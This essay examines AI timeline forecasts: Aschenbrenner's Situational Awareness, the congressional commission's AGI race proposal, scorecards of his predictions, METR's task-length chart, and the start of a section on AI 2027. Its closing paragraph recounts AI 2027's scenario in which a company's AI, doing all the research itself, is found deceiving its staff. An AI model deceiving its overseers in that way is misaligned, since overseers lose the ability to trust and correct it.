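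## Situational Awareness and the American race for AGI

Lawmakers who set compute thresholds treat growing computation as a danger to watch. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same growth to argue that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China did. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company fired him that April. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* gives his account that he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak.

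In the 165-page *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and wrote that this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". By AGI he meant AI that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and soon nearly any remote job. He published his graphs for everyone and launched an investment fund alongside them, whereas Cotra had asked readers not to spread hers.

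### Counting the orders of magnitude

In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner measured how much AI training had grown between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, then asked whether the next four years would bring as much again. He estimated that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms add another half.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years at the trend rate | His range for the end of 2027 |
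|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute (the sum) | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From raw model to chatbot | Not counted | From chatbot to agent |

Four years at the trend rate gives four OOMs, a 10,000-fold increase, but Aschenbrenner's best guess was five, or 100,000-fold. He could reach five by assuming that a company would build a cluster costing more than $100 billion by the end of 2027, which he thought plausible but less likely than a smaller one. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 also brings the total closer to five, because the end of 2027 is almost five years later. The extra OOM matters because four would be too few to repeat the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

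The growth rates in Situational Awareness were reasonable. Epoch AI's estimate for training compute is somewhat higher, and the threefold yearly gain from algorithms that Alexander reported is about half an order of magnitude, which is close to the rate Situational Awareness used.

"Unhobbling" means removing handicaps that keep a trained model from using what it has learned. A model does badly on maths problems when it has to answer immediately, and letting it work through the steps can improve its results as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. On SWE-Bench, a test of real software-engineering tasks, GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself and 14 to 23% inside Devin, a program that helped it work as an agent. Aschenbrenner left these gains out of his total because he found them hard to convert into orders of magnitude.

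He expected another large gain from letting models reason for longer. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. A model that could use millions would be doing the equivalent of months of human thought. In the board game Hex, researchers had found that 1.2 OOMs more computation during play could replace one OOM of training. If the same held for language models, four OOMs more reasoning could replace about three OOMs of training. This was probably his best technical prediction, as companies began releasing reasoning models three months after he published it.

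### From OOMs to a school grade

Aschenbrenner translated effective compute into ability by comparing each model to a student. GPT-2 was like a preschooler who could barely count to five, GPT-3 like an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4 like a smart high-school student who beat most others on standard exams. He reasoned that another jump of the same size should produce something like a PhD or a leading expert.

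Age is not a unit of machine ability, and the compute data do not show that the step from high school to research is the same size as the step from preschool to high school. Taken literally, the comparison with children would mean that the models grew from about age four to age seventeen in four years, roughly three times as fast as a child. Gaining another thirteen years of age would make them thirty, old enough to have a doctorate and a research job.

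In a standard compute forecast, his threshold would be about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute, which is 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cotra's short-horizon anchor of 10³² FLOP assumed the algorithms of 2020, and three years of threefold annual improvement would reduce it to about 4 × 10³⁰. The closeness of two such different guesses is mildly reassuring, but nobody has tested either of them. If automating research takes eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4 instead of five, the date moves to 2031 at his growth rate.

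Aschenbrenner expected more than ten orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress this decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade under Moore's law. He expected growth to slow sharply in the early 2030s, because companies could hardly spend more than a trillion dollars on a cluster and would have used up the one-time gains from designing chips specially for AI. He therefore argued that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over OOMs instead of years. A forecaster who does this may have a late median for AGI's arrival, but the most likely year should still fall around the end of this decade. This argument is better than the comparison with school grades, and it supports a more modest conclusion than AGI by 2027.

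The grades are also hard to disprove. GPT-4 did well on school exams but failed 98% of the SWE-Bench tasks, so its apparent grade level depended on the test. Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison was "difficult and flawed", but he attributed most of the failures to hobbling. If failures are blamed on hobbling while successes still count as evidence of intelligence, no test result can lower the grade.

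He had stronger evidence that people underestimate the trend. In 2021, when researchers released MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models solved about 5% of them. A year later they solved 50%, far more than professional forecasters had expected, and by 2024 they solved over 90%. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will soon stop improving, but it is less useful for estimating how many OOMs separate a high test score from the ability to do a researcher's job.

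### Lawfare's four "leaps of faith"

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by the legal site Lawfare, criticized this weak point in the forecast. He objected that competent high-school students can do many jobs that GPT-4 couldn't, and that putting people and models on one axis hides how differently they fail. A student can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief.

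His second objection was that language models matched patterns and could not reason. A model trained on "A is B" often failed to work out that B is A. GPT-4 solved less than 10% of arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%.

Kannegieter also doubted that developers would find enough good data. Analysts expected high-quality public text to run out by about 2028, and much expertise has never been written down. The word "hallucination" appears only once in Aschenbrenner's 165 pages, but Kannegieter argued that an AI researcher that sometimes invents results and then builds on them would soon be useless.

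Aschenbrenner had already replied to the point about data. He compared training to skimming a textbook, whereas a student reads a few pages, thinks, tries some problems and learns from mistakes. Models might learn more from the same text if they practised too, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo first imitated human players and then improved by playing itself. Kannegieter thought this was faith that someone would find a solution. Most work has no clear winner, unlike a game of Go. Aschenbrenner himself saw "a very real chance things stall out".

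Later results contradict the claim about reasoning. ARC's organisers reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on a harder version of the puzzles, and AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Many of the proofs have been checked by computer, which would catch a hallucinated step. Kannegieter's point about Go still applies somewhat to research whose results are slow or expensive to check.

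Kannegieter was right that the date matters for policy. With ten more years, governments could fund safety research and build trust with rivals. Leaders who believe they have only three years could "rationalize almost anything" to win the race.

### The politics built on the forecast

Aschenbrenner's political conclusions depend on claims about war, China and the American government as well as on his arithmetic. He began with an intelligence explosion, arguing that once AI could do AI research, companies could run millions of copies and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

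In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that whoever led on superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. His main example was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the coalition's technological lead, and that in a fast intelligence explosion even a few months might be enough.

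The Gulf War shows what better weapons can do to a country without nuclear arms. To extend the argument to China, which has them, Aschenbrenner had to suppose that superintelligence could find hidden submarines and disable nuclear forces with millions of tiny drones. This may be possible, but no trend line supports it. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* rightly treats the idea as a claim that needs its own argument, and traces it to Bostrom, who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow world domination.

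Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" China's leaders recognized the importance of AGI, and did not claim that China was already racing. He thought China could then make adequate chips, build power plants faster than the United States, and steal whatever else it needed. He also thought better algorithms might soon give American labs the same advantage as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but that the labs' security was so poor that spies could easily steal those algorithms. He therefore wanted the government to help secure the labs.

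He also argued that a large lead would make AI safer. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to check that its systems were under control, but a country two months ahead could not. He thought a treaty would be too easy to break. But a public campaign to win may persuade the other side to speed up, which would shrink the lead that was supposed to make the pause possible. *AI 2027* later described such a race ending in disaster.

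In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI programme by 2027 or 2028. He expected leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He compared Washington to governments in early 2020, which ignored the exponential spread of Covid until it was close and then spent trillions of dollars within weeks. He called the prediction "not normative, but descriptive", but he also described the programme as the only sane option, so readers could easily take the prediction as advice.

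*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that secrecy helps only if some step is too hard for a rival to reproduce. The software that turns a model into an agent is unlikely to be such a step, since a few engineers at the writer's own start-up built an effective version in a few months. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner because he expected much of the coming progress from such improvements, and those that are easier to make are harder to keep from China.

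### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 a similar idea received official support. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China.

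The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that makes firms fill defence orders first. The recommendation carries no individual's name, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. Several defended the idea in public, including Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, and Michael Kuiken, whom Axios interviewed with the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, for *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

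Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States build it. Lovely pointed out that China's 2017 AI plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030, set targets that looked like ordinary industrial growth. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens.

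Lovely also found basic mistakes in the report, which referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a model. The report defined AGI as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, then added that AGI would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards, so a programme to build AGI would have no clear point at which it was finished.

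One reader replied that such errors hardly matter if AGI is close, and that a plan from 2017 is a poor guide to China's private intentions in 2024. The second point is fair, and the commission also received classified briefings and could put findings in a classified annex, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that the commission had none. But it asked Congress for an enormous public programme, and Helberg made the claim about China publicly. He did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

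Later evidence mostly supports Lovely. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a meeting whose participants warned against treating the competition as a symmetrical race, because China was putting more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) draws the same contrast. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in early 2025, however, Kuiken said Americans should assume that China's best work is "behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). That assumption may be sensible caution for a defence planner, but no evidence could count against it.

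It is hard to show that Aschenbrenner's essay influenced the commission. The commissioners certainly had time to read it. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) gave readers ten lessons from it in June, Ivanka Trump posted about it in September, and the commission's report was current to 11 October. Both Aschenbrenner and the commission compared the task to the Manhattan Project, but that is the obvious comparison for any huge, urgent government technology programme. A commission focused on the risks from China also already had reason to recommend beating it. Kuiken had other sources too. He told ChinaTalk, in *The China Commission's Report*, that he had spent years working with the Senate leader Chuck Schumer and reading intelligence.

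The differences between the two proposals also weaken the case that Aschenbrenner influenced the commission. Aschenbrenner gave a date, cared most about security, and wanted a lead partly so that the United States could slow down for safety. The commission's recommendation has no date, and the two measures it lists are about money and supplies. Helberg's claim that China was already racing went further than anything Aschenbrenner had written.

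The essay and the recommendation ended up supporting the same campaign. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national programme would require, cites the commission, Ivanka Trump's post and the essay together. The language of a race has also reached military writing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, in a Marine Corps University journal, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the free world "win the AGI race".

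Congress did not follow the commission's advice. The US still had no national AGI project in mid-2026, and the main frontier AI bills of that year would put duties on private developers instead. Security agencies have become more involved, for example through the president's order on voluntary testing, but this is far from a merger of the leading companies.

The word "race" may be misleading because it implies that the United States and China have the same goal and that the first to reach it wins for good. If China mainly wants AI in its factories, the two governments are partly competing for different things. If a rival can copy a system within months, arriving first may bring only a short advantage. The United States had the atomic bomb for just four years before the Soviet Union tested one.

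### Two years of scorecards

Aschenbrenner's forecasts are unusually easy to check because many contain numbers. Nathan Delisle audited them in June 2025, and Jamie Harris evaluated them in March 2026. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* followed in June 2026. The table combines the results of all three.

| Forecast | Delisle's audit, June 2025 | Evaluations in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows 0.5 OOM a year | xAI's Grok 3 was 0.3 to 0.4 OOM above the line; several other models were below it | On track |
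| Algorithms add 0.5 OOM a year | 0.2 to 0.8 OOM | On track |
| Unhobbling continues | Worth perhaps 0.2 to 0.9 OOM a year | No separate grade |
| Largest cluster has about 300,000 chips by mid-2025 | 100,000 to 150,000 | No separate grade |
| AI investment doubles every year | Four companies planned about $320 billion of capital spending, against a forecast of $300 billion for AI worldwide | Ahead of forecast |
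| AI revenue reaches a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Early target of $10 billion met | At most about $60 billion in March |
| Models outperform college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Not graded | On track, judging by test scores |
| Open models fall behind | Not graded | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Not graded | Open |
| Government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not graded | Open |

The three scorecards are weaker evidence than three independent evaluations would be. Harris had Anthropic's model Claude do the substantive analysis and Google's Gemini check it. Claude also gathered the evidence for the June scorecard, whose writer warned that more than 30% of the text was probably AI-generated. The two evaluations may therefore share Claude's mistakes. On effective compute, the June scorecard just repeated Delisle's verdict from a year earlier.

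Delisle's estimate of algorithmic progress contains an error that favours the forecast. He estimated that public improvements had made training 3.5 to 10 times as efficient since GPT-4, then divided the gain by 15 months, although 27 months had passed between GPT-4's release and June 2025. Over 27 months, the gain is about 0.25 to 0.45 OOM a year, below Aschenbrenner's rate. Companies' unpublished improvements may make up the difference. The estimate for unhobbling is rougher still, because Delisle had to convert better test scores into hypothetical training compute.

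Training compute is easier to check. GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year from there, it would reach about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4 used more than that. At the same rate, it would reach 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, three times the largest run Epoch AI knows of. Either growth has slowed or companies have trained larger models without disclosing how much compute they used.

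Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was on open models. He expected leading companies' secret methods to leave open models far behind, but the June scorecard put China's DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max only three to six months behind the best private models. A commenter thought the real gap was much wider. If the scorecard is right, the error weakens his political argument more than his technical forecast, because locking down the labs would delay a rival by only months. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) also found that the forecasts about computing and energy had held up better than the political ones.

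Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 has a year left to come true. The June scorecard rated it as open because no AI had shown that it could do research by itself from start to finish, but that judgement soon became outdated. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That is well short of his standard for AGI, which was that it could do all the work of a researcher or engineer. Still, his date looks much more reasonable now than it did to most of his critics in 2024.

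### The hedge fund

Aschenbrenner also bet on his forecast through an investment fund. Kannegieter noted in August 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for the fund, which gave him a financial reason to make AI progress sound fast. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course on AI governance, later put the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion.

The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026. It lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. These figures imply that $100 invested at the start of the year grew to about $539 by the end of June, then fell to $188.50 by the end of September. Admirers and critics can each cite one of these returns, but Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 was the same in June and September.

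Borrowing makes such results even harder to interpret, because an investor can be right about where a price will end up and still lose most of their money. Suppose an investor has $100, borrows $200 and buys $300 of chip shares. A 30% fall leaves shares worth $210, or $10 after the debt. If the lender then makes the investor sell until the shares are again worth three times the investor's own money, the investor is left with $30 of shares and $20 of debt. When the price recovers fully, the shares are worth about $43, which leaves the investor about $23 after repaying the debt, a 77% loss. Someone who had bought the same shares without borrowing would have lost nothing.

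Even when a fund doesn't borrow, its gains on shares depend on whether events go better than other investors expected. Chip makers can prosper for years without anyone building AGI, and their shares can fall while AI is improving quickly if interest rates rise or a competitor appears. The fund's gains suggest that Aschenbrenner saw the demand for computing before much of the market did, but they can't show whether five more orders of magnitude of effective compute would take AI from the level of a high-school student to that of a researcher.

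## METR's chart of task length

Aschenbrenner used school grades to translate amounts of computation into levels of ability. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measures ability directly, in hours of skilled human work. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

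### Timing people, then testing models

The original test had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick which of four file names is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing share trades run thirty times faster. A computer can mark all the answers.

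Kwa and colleagues had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks. These professionals had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average that one very slow person does not distort much. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

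probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). Fitting the curve for each model gives β, which sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a horizon of about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Those two points determine the curve of success rate against task length, which implies that the model would succeed on about 96% of 5-minute tasks, 20% of 2.5-hour tasks, and 5% of 8-hour tasks.

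### From an hour to 27 hours

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Reaching 55 minutes six years later took nearly eleven doublings, one every seven months or slightly less. Kwa and colleagues fitted a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

METR extended the line to 167 hours, the number of working hours in a month. New employees start to become useful after about that long, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform people given a month for a task could found start-ups and make scientific discoveries. METR's central estimate was that AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029. On the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025, AI would probably get there in 2027 or even late 2026. The forecast was more modest than Aschenbrenner's because it concerned software tasks, not AGI.

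The table compares later results with the original trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and doubling every seven months.

| Published | Model | 50% time horizon | Original trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 55 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 2.2 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 2.7 hours |
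| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours | 6.6 hours |

METR changed its tasks over time, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but a fourfold gap by November is hard to explain by that alone. Others had noticed the faster growth earlier. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. When METR revised its tasks in early 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November.

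Going from 27 hours to a month of work (167 hours) takes about 2.6 doublings (log₂(167 ÷ 27)). That would take nine and a half months at the new rate and eighteen at the old one. The next table also shows the wait if the true figure is half of 27 hours, and if the user wants 80% success. In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, so the last row divides the horizon by five.

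| Starting point in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 13.5 hours (METR's figure is twice too high) | December 2027 | January 2029 |
| 5.4 hours (80% success) | May 2028 | October 2029 |

Halving the starting horizon delays the date by only one doubling time. The growth rate matters more, and nobody knows whether it will last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. By November there was no sign of a slowdown. Kwa and colleagues thought that AI doing AI research would probably speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it.

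### A chart everyone had seen

The chart spread beyond people who read technical papers. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople posted screenshots of it "to death" on X, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Transformer also quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI and used it in the model behind *AI 2027*.

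By February 2026 the chart had reached general news outlets. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told the British radio station's listeners that the whole tech world sometimes seemed to be "hanging on the latest update to one graph", and that the newest results had taken the mood "from feverish to panicked". In April, journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) called it the most famous chart in AI and warned that it might soon be obsolete.

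Some specialists changed their expectations because of the chart, though not always towards earlier dates. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. They reached little more than two, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* cited the steeper line as a sign that AGI might well be about three years away. Both writers already followed AI closely, so their reactions are weak evidence of what a radio listener took from the same chart.

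OpenAI and Google have also begun to publish data on the length of tasks their models complete internally, and critics now use those figures to argue against METR's chart.

### What people read into it

Grace Huckins reported in MIT Technology Review that people often misunderstand the chart, and METR's staff agree. Sydney Von Arx of METR told Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph" in various ways. The journalist Derek Thompson, who quotes the remark, came to expect AI to be more disruptive than sceptics believe but to have less economic impact than most enthusiasts predict.

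A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 27 hours. The most natural mistake is to think that the model can work by itself for that long. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which answers common questions about the chart. A model also can't lengthen its horizon by doing many small jobs in a row. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one.

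The 50% success rate applies only to METR's tasks, though people also take it to mean that AI can do half of all work. It is an average, and success rates vary widely even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could confidently delegate the first group if they knew which tasks were in it, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

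The people METR timed were also new to the work, more like a new hire or a freelancer than someone who had maintained the same software for years. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few real repair jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If that ratio held for the 2026 tasks, a 27-hour job would take an insider about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. The insider's time is more relevant to a company deciding whether to replace an experienced employee.

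Press reports kept some of the caveats and dropped others. Coast FM correctly explained that the chart concerned software development, but then reported that AI was getting "twice as good" every seven months, which is not the same as being able to do tasks twice as long. In November a small technology site ran a story by Faisal (2026) under the headline *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The rest of the headline mentioned AI's poor judgement, but not that "can finish" meant finishing half the time.

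Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal both gave the original doubling time as four months, but the paper's figure was seven. This error makes AI progress look less surprising, because a fall from seven months to 3.6 nearly doubles the speed, while a fall from four barely changes it.

The trend could be real even if most people who shared the chart misunderstood the vertical axis, so none of these mistakes is a reason to doubt it.

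### How exact the numbers are

Each point on the chart is a rough estimate. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than twenty. One of the original paper's main authors, listing its limits for METR, said they had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. It therefore makes little sense to claim that one company's model beat another's by 10%.

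The intervals widened as models improved. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would take to do them. The original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. The revision early that year added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, but by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from the harder tasks METR introduced in November.

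METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are another weakness. Professionals made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286, or only three or four successes for each task that anyone finished. METR ignored the failed attempts. In a LessWrong reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for them raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, because the tasks are harder than METR had assumed. If the estimates were consistently wrong by as much as two people's times usually differ, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

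It makes sense that the slope holds up so well. If METR overstates every task's length by the same factor, every model's horizon rises by that factor and the line moves up without tilting. Random errors mostly cancel out across tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of ten thousand. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR lists this possibility among its limits, because most of the longest tasks have no human timings. If METR overestimates the length of those tasks in particular, some of the acceleration in 2025 may not be real. A related problem is that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out and asked METR for the data to check.

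Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), questioned in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* whether a doubling of task length always represents the same amount of progress. They refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore go from three minutes to thirty much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made part of the growth before 2025 easier to achieve. It cannot have made the growth since then easier, because the best models had already passed thirty minutes, and beyond that point the relation is close to a straight line.

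### Software tests and ordinary work

The more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can mark them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, responding to the original paper in *The latest AI scaling graph*, accepted that Kwa and colleagues had made no claim about tasks in general, though people who posted the chart had. He also suspected that companies had been creating training data aimed at software tests, which would make progress on them look faster than progress elsewhere.

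METR concedes much of this in its list of limits. Any task a computer can mark automatically can also be used to train models by reinforcement learning, so it is hard to build an automatically marked test that doesn't overstate the models' ability. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. One horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

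A 50% success rate is also much less useful in some settings than in others. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* contrasts a programmer who checks every result and keeps the good ones with a company whose AI sends its work straight to customers. The programmer may find that rate transformative, while the company needs between 95% and 99.9%. METR cannot measure horizons at such high rates. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

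The defence of the chart is that time horizons differ between kinds of work but seem to grow at similar rates. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at about the same pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of the SWE-Bench test, horizons doubled faster, about every 70 days, although the estimates of how long the easy tasks take were probably too low, which exaggerates the speed. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an outside analysis, argued that such a clear trend across very different tasks suggested that METR was measuring something real.

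This is good evidence against the idea that the trend is an accident of one test, but it is less convincing about the recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures of AI ability began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that the change might be limited to programming, mathematics and other work with answers that are easy to check.

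Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own staff's work with an extrapolation of METR's chart. The extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

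Naam's ratios overstate the case against METR, because the 26.7 hours was reconstructed from another index of AI ability, not measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete. Suppose a quarter of the requests employees make are impossible, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential. Then no model can succeed more than 75% of the time at any length, so even a very capable model has an 80% horizon of zero. Naam discusses impossible tasks in the replies to the article. But employers also have to deal with unclear requests, and a test that leaves them out will overestimate how much work AI can take over.

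In November, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

In its November update, METR also tried to measure this kind of work. It had models score philosophical arguments and design new tests of AI, which its researchers judged. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. The models had still improved. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Such ratings are much harder to extrapolate than hours, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult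 to establish.

Even a reliable trend in horizons would not show how quickly AI speeds up research. To measure that, METR would need to know how much time people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its answers and repairing its mistakes. Doubling the horizon might halve how often a person has to step in, but each remaining failure could be more complicated and slower to fix. METR used other evidence to estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

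## AI 2027 and its changing dates

In April 2025, a month after METR introduced its chart, a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about where such trends might lead. The story follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and builds a superintelligence. It has two endings. People disagreed about what the year in the title meant.

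### A forecast told as a story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of war game) and comments from more than 100 people.

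Kokotajlo explained the plot to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat six weeks after publication. In early 2027, OpenBrain's AI becomes good enough to replace software engineers, which speeds up AI research. By the third quarter, AI does all the research itself. Staff then find signs that it is deceiving them, and the company must choose between an easy fix and a thorough one.

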